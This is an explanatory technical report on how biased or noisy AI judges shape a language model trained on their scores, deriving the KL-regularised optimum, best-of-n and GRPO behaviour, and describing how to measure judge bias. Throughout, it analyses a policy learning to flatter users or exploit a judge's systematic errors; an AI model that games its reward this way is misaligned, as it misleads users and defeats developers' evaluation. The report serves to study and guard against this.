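# Why consistent judge bias shifts a trained policy more than random judge noise

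## Judge scores, KL penalties and the kinds of error

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the responses of another language model. Developers use judges for questions that no simple program can answer, such as whether an essay reads well or whether medical advice covers what a patient needs to know. They may train the second model to earn higher scores or keep only the responses that score well, and the judge's mistakes affect the result in both cases.

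Large laboratories now commonly use language models to grade responses during training. Developers used to collect many human ratings and use them to train a separate reward model, a network that outputs a single number for each response. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes dropping such reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained grades each response against a rubric (a list of criteria).

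A judge that scores flattery slightly too high and a judge that makes random scoring errors affect a model trained on their scores differently. The size of their errors is a poor guide to which judge changes the model more.

### From a score to an update

The model in training is usually called the *policy*. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response, and training changes those probabilities. In each training step, the developer's software takes a prompt, such as "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", and samples several responses from the policy. The judge scores each response, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the better-scoring ones more probable.

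In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge scores a response 0 or 1 on each of several separate constraints. The reward is the mean of those scores. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge sees the query, the response and a single criterion, and returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which the software divides by 4.

Many of these systems update the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For four responses, scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and the update makes the last response more probable and the first less probable.

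Only score differences within a group affect training, so a judge that gives every response 0.3 extra points has no effect on the policy. If only flattering responses get the extra points, the bias changes which responses score higher than others. When all responses in a group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group, which is why *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) counts such groups when it measures how useful a judge is for training.

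*MatrixReward* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, as the policy and uses the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge. Training passes over 2,560 queries three times in 480 steps, and the policy produces eight responses to each query on each pass. The judge therefore has 61,440 responses to score, even in this fairly small experiment.

### Distance from the reference policy

Unchecked, this loop can move the policy far towards whatever the judge scores highest, so developers often subtract a penalty for distance from the *reference policy*, the model before this stage of training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of a response's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the new policy's responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

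Suppose that responses come in two sorts, flattering and plain, and that the reference policy flatters 10% of the time. For a policy that flatters 20% of the time, the divergence is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044 nats.

For a policy that flatters half the time, the same calculation gives a divergence of 0.51 nats. The shift in percentage points is four times as large, but the divergence is more than eleven times as large, so the KL penalty is small for small shifts and grows faster than the shift does.

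Training with a KL penalty aims at the policy with the highest value of

average judge score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

The penalty coefficient β is the number of points subtracted from the score for each nat the policy moves. Suppose a judge gives flattering responses 0.3 extra points. Going from 10% flattery to 50% then raises the average score by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points. The penalty for that move is about 0.05 points at β = 0.1, which is less than the gain, but 0.51 points at β = 1, which is more. A larger β therefore means less movement, and an exact formula gives the policy with the highest average score after the penalty.

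Papers differ in how they write the coefficient on the KL divergence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a mathematical study of how training on human preferences increases agreement with users' false beliefs, multiplies the divergence by 1/β, where this report uses β. A larger β in that paper therefore means the policy moves further, and a value of 10 there corresponds to 0.1 here.

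Published KL coefficients (β) tend to be small. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses 0.1 with eight responses per prompt, and *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 0.02 with four. These figures are not directly comparable, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. If every score is multiplied by ten, the same β restrains the policy a tenth as much, and GRPO rescales the scores again when it divides by the standard deviation. Within one set-up, though, the coefficient can determine whether training changes the policy much. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained at β = 0.04 with the paper's own reward, ProRubric, ended near its starting point. It scored 53.6, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model, and its responses were 3,300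 characters long, compared with 3,000.

Developers can also use a judge without updating the policy. In *best-of-n sampling*, they draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one the judge scores highest. Raising n, like lowering β, selects more strongly for high judge scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the resulting divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 nats for the best of 8 and only 5.9 for the best of 1,000. They also found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain in score, so the same number of nats does not mean the same amount of selection in both methods.

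### Four parts of a score

The score that a judge gives to a response is a sum of four parts:

score = true quality + directional bias + persistent error + fresh noise.

*True quality* is what the developer wants to reward. A response to the exercise question has high true quality when it names real benefits, such as stronger bones and a healthier heart, and explains them clearly.

*Directional bias* is how many more points, on average, a judge gives responses with some recognizable trait than equally good responses without it. Flattery is a common example. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote plain answers to exaggerate one trait at a time. Their flattering answer to a question about exercise begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Across 100 queries in which the user voices an opinion, language models acting as judges chose the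 flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Judges can also favour less familiar traits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a spread of goblin metaphors in ChatGPT to a reward that favoured creature words.

*Persistent error* recurs whenever the judge scores the same response, but is not tied to any general trait of responses. For example, a judge model that has learned the wrong year for one obscure treaty marks down a response with the right year every time it scores it, while responses about other treaties are unaffected. Automatic tests of computer programs can have similar errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines tests for particular programming tasks that let wrong programs pass, and contrasts these stable, task-specific errors with the random corruption that most robustness studies inject.

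*Fresh noise* changes each time the judge scores the same response. One source is sampling. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a judge that generates "True" or "False" for each criterion, with the word sampled from a probability distribution. If "True" has a probability of 0.7, the same response passes about seven times in ten. Fresh noise has a mean of zero for every response by definition, so if 0.7 is itself the wrong average for that response, the discrepancy belongs to the bias or to the persistent error.

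*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) divides errors into only two kinds: random noise, which is independent of the prompt and the response once the true verdict is fixed, and systematic error, which depends on them. Systematic error here includes both the judge that overrates flattery and the judge with the wrong treaty date. These two cases are worth separating because a policy can learn to flatter on every prompt, but learning the wrong date doesn't help it on other questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, likewise concludes that the most important factor is whether the policy can find and reproduce an error, rather than how often the error occurs.

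Trouble of this kind has an older name, Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. Garrabrant had proposed the four types earlier and Manheim helped to write them up, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Two of them matter most for judge scores. In the *regressional* Goodhart effect, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky error, so true quality rises less than the score does. In the *extremal* Goodhart effect, selection reaches responses so unusual that the relation between score and quality seen in ordinary responses no longer holds. (The remaining two, causal and adversarial, concern interventions that break the link between measure and goal, and agents with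 goals of their own.)

### A running example

One imaginary judge, with round numbers, is enough to show how the parts of the score compete.

- True quality has a standard deviation of 1 point among the reference policy's responses. This fixes the unit: if quality follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of responses lie within a point of the average.
- The reference policy flatters the user in 10% of its responses. Flattery is uncommon, but training will meet it constantly, since 57% of groups of eight contain at least one flattering response.
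- Flattery is unrelated to quality. Flattering responses are as good, on average, as plain ones, so an accurate judge would give the policy no reason to flatter more or less than before.
- The judge adds 0.3 points for flattery. This is the directional bias, b = 0.3.
- The judge's random error has a standard deviation of 1 point, as large as the variation in quality itself. How much of it is persistent and how much is fresh stays open for now, because the division affects the outcome.

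The bias is mild compared with that of real judges. Given a flattering and a plain response of equal quality, the imaginary judge scores the flattering one higher 58% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured rates of 75–85%, though their rewritten answers were heavily flattering.

The bias is also very hard to see in the usual statistics. Random error accounts for about half of the variation in this judge's scores, while the bias accounts for 0.4%. Without the bias, the judge would pick the better of two random responses 75% of the time, and adding the bias lowers that by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A developer who checked only the judge's accuracy would conclude that random error was the whole problem, even though a bias of 0.3 points can affect the trained policy more than random error over three times as large.

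Consistent bias shifts a trained policy more than random noise because the noise averages out over many scored responses. In a group of eight responses with one flattering response, the gap between its score and the mean of the other seven varies from group to group with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a bias of 0.3 points is hard to detect. Over 61,440 scored responses, as in the *MatrixReward* run, with flattery still at 10% and every error independent, the gap between the average flattering score and the average plain score has a standard deviation of only about 0.02 points. The bias is some fifteen times as large. Over that many responses, random errors push the policy towards flattery about as often as away from it, while the bias keeps pushing in the same direction.

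That answer depends on several conditions, any of which can fail with real judges. Errors average out only when there are many of them and they are independent. Best-of-n sampling typically scores each response once and keeps the highest-scoring one, along with any lucky error in its score, and rescoring doesn't remove an error that the judge repeats every time. The errors must also have thin tails, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the error follows a bell curve. When the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores, so pushing the measure higher in that range makes things worse. Training must also last long enough for the errors to average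 out, and even that may not be enough under a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors mostly just slow learning, but that they also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty applies.

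## Deriving the policy that the objective selects

Training with a KL penalty has a single best policy, which takes only a few lines of algebra to derive. A developer who knows its form can calculate, before any training run, how a judge's errors will affect the policy.

Write x for a prompt, y for a response and r(x,y) for the judge's score. The reference policy gives response y to prompt x with probability π_ref(y|x), and the policy in training gives it with probability π(y|x). For one prompt, the objective is

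J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where both sums run over all possible responses. The first sum is the average score and the second is the KL divergence. The full objective averages J over prompts, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the prompts then separate: the best policy for all of them is the best policy for each one. So x can stay fixed and drop out of the notation.

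### Completing the objective into one KL term

Both sums weight each response by π(y), so they can merge into one. The trick is to write the score as a logarithm, r(y) = β ln exp(r(y)/β). Substituting this gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

That would be a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1 and so are not probabilities. Call their sum Z. Dividing each term by Z turns them into a proper distribution:

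π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

With π* in the denominator, the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy now appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum, β ln Z, only at π = π*. This π*, the *reward-tilted optimum*, is the reference policy with every response reweighted by exp(score/β). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this derivation. The derivation requires a positive β and an upper limit on the scores, which keeps Z finite. A judge that scores from 0 to 4 meets the second condition.

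*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the optimum, r(y) − β ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)] has the same value for every response. High-scoring responses gain probability until the penalty offsets their higher scores.

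### Score differences and probability ratios

Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. Comparing two responses doesn't require it, because Z cancels:

ln [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

The pairwise rule is that the log-ratio of two responses' probabilities changes by their score difference divided by β. If one response scores 0.3 points more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 1.35 at β = 1 and by a factor of 20 at β = 0.1.

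Two responses with equal scores have the same probability ratio under π* as under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives one correct answer 99 times as often as another, and the judge scores both the same, π* also gives it 99 times as often. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* discusses this kind of concentration. With equal rewards and a weak penalty, the target policy itself tends to put its probability on one high-reward region, whichever algorithm the developer uses to reach it.

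For example, suppose the reference policy can give only three responses to the question about exercise: a good plain one, an equally good one that flatters the user, and a weak plain one. The judge scores the flattering response 0.3 points too high, and β is 0.5.

| Response | Reference probability | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Probability × weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, plain | 0.50 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.68 |
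| Good, flattering | 0.10 | 1.3 | 13.46 | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| Weak, plain | 0.40 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 5.44, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The ratio of the flattering response's probability to the good plain one's rose from 0.2 to 0.36. This is an increase by a factor of exp(0.3/0.5) = 1.82, which matches the pairwise rule.

The new policy averages 1.00 points and has moved 0.31 nats from the reference, which leaves 0.85 after the penalty. The reference policy averages 0.63 and incurs no penalty. A policy that always gave the flattering response would average 1.3, but it would have moved 2.3 nats and would score only 0.15 after the penalty, less than the reference policy.

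Flattery rose from 10% to 25% here, but the bias caused only 10 points of that rise. An accurate judge would have scored both good responses at 1, and flattery would still have reached 15%, because the flattering response is better than the weak one.

### How often a trait appears

A real model has far too many responses to list, so a developer counts a trait instead. Let g(y) be 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for one without it, and write w(y) for the weight exp(r(y)/β). The trait's frequency in the reference policy is the average of g, written E[g], where E always means an average over the reference policy's responses. Z is the average weight, E[w]. Under π*, the frequency is E[g·w]/E[w], so the change is

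E[g·w]/E[w] − E[g] = (E[g·w] − E[g]·E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / Z.

Shapira and colleagues prove this as their first theorem. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so they write the weight as exp(βr). The identity holds exactly at any penalty strength and for any bounded quantity, such as a graded measure of agreement. Computing it requires only samples from the reference policy and their scores. In the three-response example, the covariance is 0.80, and dividing by 5.44 gives 0.147, the rise from 10% to just under 25%.

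For a trait that is either present or absent, the change takes a more readable form:

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the trait's starting frequency, m₁ is the average weight of responses with the trait and m₀ is the average weight of the others. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model which almost never shows a trait is nearly safe from amplification, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. That is true only while the weights are not too unequal. If responses with the trait carry 1,000 times the weight of the others, a trait that starts at 1% ends at 91%. At β = 0.04, a uniform advantage of 0.28 points is enough to produce such a ratio.

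Whether a trait becomes more or less common depends on whether responses with it have a higher average weight than responses without it, and they can have a higher average weight despite a lower average score. Suppose that among responses with the trait, nine in ten score 0 and the rest score 4, while every response without it scores 0.5. The average score is 0.4 with the trait and 0.5 without it. At β = 10, the average weights are 1.049 and 1.051, so the trait becomes slightly rarer. At β = 1, they are 6.4 and 1.6, and a trait that started at 10% rises to 30%. Shapira and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which a few very high scores reverse the direction of the change.

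When score differences are small compared with β, a simpler formula is good enough. Subtracting the average score from every score leaves π* unchanged, and the weight exp(r/β) is then close to 1 + r/β, while Z is close to 1. The change becomes approximately

Cov(g, r) / β,

which for a present-or-absent trait is p(1 − p) times the gap in average score, divided by β. In the three-response example this gives 0.134, against the exact 0.147. At β = 0.05 it gives a rise of 134 percentage points, which is impossible. The exact rise is 89.

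The approximation fails because it assumes the starting slope stays constant. Shapira and colleagues show that as 1/β grows, the trait's frequency rises at a rate equal to the covariance of trait and score *under the current policy*. That covariance changes with the policy and approaches zero as nearly all responses come to have the trait.

### The best-of-n counterpart

Best-of-n sampling also reweights the reference policy, but with different weights. Let U(y) be the score quantile of response y, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. For y to win, one of the n draws must be y and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Any of the n draws can be the winner, so with no ties, the probability of y becomes

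π_ref(y) · n · U(y)^(n−1).

At n = 8, the weight is 8 for the top-ranked response, 0.06 for the median response and almost zero for responses below the median. The same steps as before give the change in a trait's frequency, which Shapira and colleagues write as n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)).

The KL divergence follows from these weights. The quantile u of a random response is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is therefore the winner's average value of ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the winner, ln u averages −1/n, which leaves the formula that Gao and colleagues give:

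KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The judge no longer appears in the formula, so a perfect judge and one that scores at random move the policy by the same number of nats, provided that neither gives tied scores.

This formula is exact for continuous scores, but many papers have used it as if it always held. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound for a finite set of responses with distinct scores. The exact probability of selecting a response is U^n − V^n, where V is the share of responses that score strictly lower. In the three-response example, the best of 4 is the flattering response 34% of the time, the good plain one 63% and the weak one 3%. The policy moves 0.50 nats, whereas the formula gives 0.64.

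The error is negligible when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For the best of 16, with no response more likely than one in a million, that is 0.0005 nats. Long free-text answers easily meet this condition, unlike one-word answers. With two equally likely responses, the formula gives 3.6 nats for the best of 100, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

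Coarse scores cause the same problem even when every response is different. If a judge only passes or fails responses and the developer picks at random among those that pass, best-of-n can at most remove the failures. For a judge that passes half of all responses, the limit is again 0.69 nats.

The bound also depends on the direction of the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of distance. For the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference policy's responses, the bound is n − 1 − ln n, or 4.9 nats for the best of 8, compared with 1.2 nats in the usual direction.

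### Score sizes and ranks

The tilted optimum depends on the gaps between scores, whereas best-of-n depends only on their order. Suppose the judge raises the flattering response's score in the three-response example from 1.3 to 3 points. At β = 0.5, the response's probability under π* rises from 25% to 91%, but the best of 4 still selects it 34% of the time. If the judge instead lowers the score to 1.001, a thousandth of a point above the equally good plain response, the probability under π* falls to 15%, as if there were no bias, and the best of 4 still selects the flattering response 34% of the time. Best-of-n is therefore less sensitive than the tilted optimum to large overscoring, but more sensitive to a judge that consistently breaks near-ties in the same direction.

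The two methods can agree exactly, though only for one shape of score distribution. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for distinct, continuous scores they produce the same policy if and only if the quantile of a score r is

U = exp((r − c) / (β(n − 1)))

up to some ceiling c. (They too use the inverse β, converted here.) Raising this to the power n − 1 gives exp((r − c)/β), which is the tilting weight apart from a constant. Such scores bunch just below the ceiling and thin out exponentially beneath it. A bell curve has a different shape, so for the running example's judge the two methods give different policies. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that for long responses, with rewards that add up piece by piece, the difference per token shrinks towards zero. Their n grows exponentially with the length of the response,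 however, so the result says little about the best of 8.

Soft best-of-n is a hybrid of the two methods. The developer draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β). When β is close to zero, this is ordinary best-of-n, and when n is very large, it approaches π*. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that the softer choice reduces the harm from optimizing an inaccurate reward, especially when the reward is poor.

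### What real training approximates

Best-of-n sampling produces its reweighted policy exactly, but training may not reach the tilted optimum. The derivation of that optimum rests on three assumptions.

The derivation assumes a fixed reward, meaning that a response's score doesn't depend on the policy. (If the judge's score for the same response varies, r is the average.) A judge that compares each response with others from the current policy breaks this assumption, because the same response scores lower as the others improve. The DeepSeek-V4 arrangement also breaks it, because the model being trained is also the judge, so the judge changes with every update.

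The derivation also assumes a policy flexible enough to set the probability of each response separately. A neural network can't do this, since the same weights produce all its responses. The identity J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*) still holds for any policy, so the best reachable policy is the one with the smallest divergence from π*. Dymetman shows that this policy can match π* poorly, using a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A checker rewards the nine of the 27 possible sequences whose first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't copy the first symbol to the end except by repeating it throughout. At β = 0.1, the best policy that Dymetman's training found put 97% of its probability on 0, 0, 0, although π* spreads its probability over all nine. A large language model has far more freedom, but the example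 is a reason not to treat π* as a prediction of each response's exact probability when β is small.

Finally, training must converge. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains how to check this with the same identity. A policy's average score minus its penalty is below the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π*. The maximum is unknown, but two checkpoints of the same run can be compared. If the later checkpoint's average score minus penalty is 0.02 points higher at β = 0.1, its divergence from π* is 0.2 nats lower.

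Training converges to π* only if the algorithm follows the gradient of the stated objective, and some popular algorithms don't. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so software estimates the KL divergence from sampled ones. PPO (proximal policy optimization) usually takes the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, and subtracts β times that from the score. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives the correct gradient on average. Adding the same estimate directly to the training loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. GRPO adds a different estimate to the loss. That estimate has the right average value but the wrong gradient, so training optimizes something other than the stated objective.

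Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the different versions. The version with the correct gradient trained stably and produced models that did better on mathematics and science questions. GRPO's version was also stable. None of the versions has a correct gradient when an older copy of the policy generates the responses, as often happens in large training systems that generate and update in parallel.

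Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where GRPO settles instead. They set aside its clipping rule, which limits the size of single updates. Let A be a response's standardized score, as GRPO calculates it. With large groups, GRPO settles where each response's probability is π_ref(y) multiplied by

1 / (1 − A/β),

in place of an exponential. The cause is the penalty, whose gradient matches that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction. For small A/β both factors are close to 1 + A/β and the two policies barely differ. At A/β = 0.9, the exponential factor is 2.5 and GRPO's is 10.

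Vojnovic and Yun show that because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, its effective penalty coefficient is β times that standard deviation. In the running example, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so GRPO at β = 0.04 begins with an effective coefficient of about 0.057. As the policy concentrates on similar responses, the scores vary less and the penalty weakens.

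When a prompt has only two possible responses, the size of the difference between their scores can stop affecting the policy GRPO selects. With large groups and β = 0.04, which was the default in a widely used training library, GRPO gives the higher-scoring response at least 99.8% of the probability, however small the score difference. Under π*, a response that starts at 10% would reach 99.5% if it scored 0.3 points higher than the other, but only 10.7% if it scored 0.003 points higher. In groups of two, GRPO uses only the order of the scores, as best-of-n does.

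In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) show that each step of GRPO with large groups aims at the reference policy reweighted by exp(A/β), with A recalculated from the latest policy. They describe this as consistent with Vojnovic and Yun, but they assume a true KL penalty, whereas Vojnovic and Yun analyse the penalty that GRPO specifies. According to Vojnovic and Yun, restoring the tilted optimum on the raw scores requires both a penalty with the gradient of the true KL divergence and rewards that have the group mean subtracted but are not divided by the standard deviation.

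## Measuring the directional and random parts of a judge's error

To predict which policy training will select, a developer needs to know the size of the judge's bias in points and how much of its other error recurs. The developer can measure these by scoring the same responses repeatedly, then scoring matched pairs that differ in one trait, and then comparing scores with trusted labels. The comparison comes last because it requires subtracting the results of the first two measurements.

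All three should use responses from the reference policy, and the judge should run exactly as it will in training, with the same rubric, prompt wording and sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is). Small changes to this setup can alter the judge's verdicts. When Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reworded the prompt for two OpenAI judges without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases.

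### Scoring the same response again

To measure the fresh noise, which changes each time the judge scores a response, the developer scores each response k times, calculates the variance of its scores (dividing by k − 1), and averages the variances over all responses. For scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the variance is 0.07. With three scores for each of 200 responses, the developer can estimate the standard deviation of the noise to within about 3.5%, if the noise follows a bell curve.

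An average can hide very uneven noise. Yagubyan showed each of two judges 29 pairs of good responses, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the figure was above 20% for 28% of the questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 312 outputs that a judge scored three times each. All three scores agreed for 69% of the outputs, but the highest and lowest differed by 10 points or more for about one in twenty. The whole distribution of differences is worth keeping because best-of-n sampling is sensitive to occasional large errors. In the table recognition test, the judge scored eight outputs for each table, and the top-scoring ones were the same in all three rounds for only 41% of tables.

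Judges that compare two responses often prefer whichever comes first. In Yagubyan's trials, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. If the software shuffles the order at random, this preference helps each response as often as it hurts, so in training it acts as random noise that varies from one comparison to the next.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most fresh noise from the measurement, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three open models on judging whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. A single run of the best judge, Qwen 3, had a balanced accuracy of 79.4% with sampling on and 79.2% with it off. A majority vote over three sampled runs reached 80.6%. Without sampling, the judge repeats the same mistakes on every run, so the error becomes persistent.

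### Matched pairs that differ only in the trait

To estimate the directional bias b, the developer takes pairs of responses that are identical except for the trait, scores both, and averages the differences:

estimated b = average of (score with the trait − score without it).

Naturally flattering responses may also be longer, friendlier or more accurate than plain ones. Comparing the two groups' average scores instead of using the pairs would mix the effect of flattery with the effects of these other differences.

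Language models can produce the pairs by rewriting, but they change more than the developer asks for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with a trait that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to start with a consonant. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. Someone who compared only the two rewards would wrongly conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

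They fix this by having GPT-4o rewrite the review to start with a consonant, then rewrite the result to start with a vowel again. The reward model scores the two rewrites. Neither has typos and both score −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Across the whole test, the double rewrite gave estimates near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the errors of the other methods grew as typos increased.

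The double rewrite assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions, and that the reward responds to those changes in the same way whether or not the trait is present. Flattery can easily break the first assumption. If the rewriter drops a fact to make room for a compliment, only the flattering version loses the fact. If this lowers quality by 0.2 points, the running example's judge, which has a true bias of 0.3, appears to have a bias of only 0.1. Lengthening a response can instead make the bias look too large, because the extra text may contain useful information that deserves a higher score.

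An edit that also changes quality is the most serious problem in the whole procedure, because collecting more pairs does nothing to reduce it. The developer has to measure the change in quality and subtract it:

b = average score difference − average quality difference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites and also had three people compare each of 100 pairs per trait. The reward models preferred a response with lists over one without in 89.5% of cases, but people mostly liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases. Without the human verdicts, the models' preference for lists would have looked like a severe bias.

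Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, filtered their edits with another model. For each trait, they took 500 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one response, and had Gemini-2.0-Flash add the trait to the worse response and weaken it in the better one. Gemini-2.5-Pro then reassessed the edited pairs, and the researchers discarded those where its verdict no longer matched the original human preference. This left 291 pairs for length and 295 for flattery. Some of the discarded edits had probably changed the quality of the responses. But Gemini-2.5-Pro is also a judge, and if the trait biased its verdicts, the filter also removed pairs that would have misled other judges, which makes the remaining test too easy.

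Two smaller choices also affect the result. The amount of flattery in the pairs should match what the policy produces, since a judge may reward a single "Great question!" less than a paragraph of praise. Reber and colleagues also point out that removing a trait from responses that have it can have a different effect from adding it to responses that don't. Starting from the policy's own flattering responses measures the kind of flattery that will appear in training. If 10% of the policy's responses are flattering, collecting 1,000 of them takes about 10,000 samples.

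Some studies count how often an edit changes the judge's verdict instead of averaging score differences. Random noise also changes verdicts, so this method needs a control. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran each judge again on both the edited and unedited pairs. If 15% of verdicts change after the edit and 12% change without it, the edit explains little. *Judging the Judges* (2026) avoids the problem by using pairs that deserve a tie and taking the share of verdicts for the response with the trait minus the share against it. Noise adds equally to both shares, so it cancels.

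### How many pairs to score

If each score has an error with a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2. The average difference over n pairs has a standard error of √(2/n). For 1,000 pairs this is 0.045, so a bias of 0.3 is easy to detect, at almost seven standard errors.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias with the usual two-sided 5% test, the number of pairs must be

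n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / b².

That gives about 175 pairs for a bias of 0.3, 1,570 for 0.1 and 6,300 for 0.05. The smallest bias worth detecting depends on β. By the pairwise rule, a bias of 0.05 at β = 0.05 makes a flattering response 2.7 times as probable relative to an equally good plain one.

Scoring each response several times reduces the number of pairs needed but usually wastes judge calls. Suppose half of the error variance is fresh and half is persistent, and the persistent errors of the two versions are independent. With four scores per response, the developer needs about 3,900 pairs to detect a bias of 0.05, but 31,400 judge calls instead of 12,600. The extra calls are worthwhile only when pairs are hard to produce. In practice, the two versions of a response share most of their content, so part of the persistent error cancels and the developer needs fewer pairs and calls.

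The human quality check can limit how small a bias can be measured. If each human quality rating also has an error of 1 point, then 100 human-checked pairs leave a standard error of 0.14 on the quality difference. No number of judge scores can then establish a bias of 0.05, unless the edit is so simple that it clearly leaves quality unchanged.

A larger sample also does not make the result apply to a different judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds error variance that more test items do not reduce. Even a new version of the same model needs a new measurement. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same providers and found that average essay scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

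### Trusted labels for the persistent error

Neither repeated scoring nor statistics on how consistently a judge applies its rubric can reveal persistent error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which a standard reliability coefficient is 0.52, the same value an error-free scorer would get on those responses. The coefficient mostly reflects which responses are in the test.

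The developer therefore needs labels from a better source, usually careful human raters, for a sample of the reference policy's responses. The gap between the judge's score and the label has a variance of

b²p(1 − p) + persistent variance + fresh variance / k + label variance,

where p is the trait's frequency and k is the number of judge scores averaged for each response. Every term except the persistent variance is known from the earlier steps or from comparing the human raters with each other.

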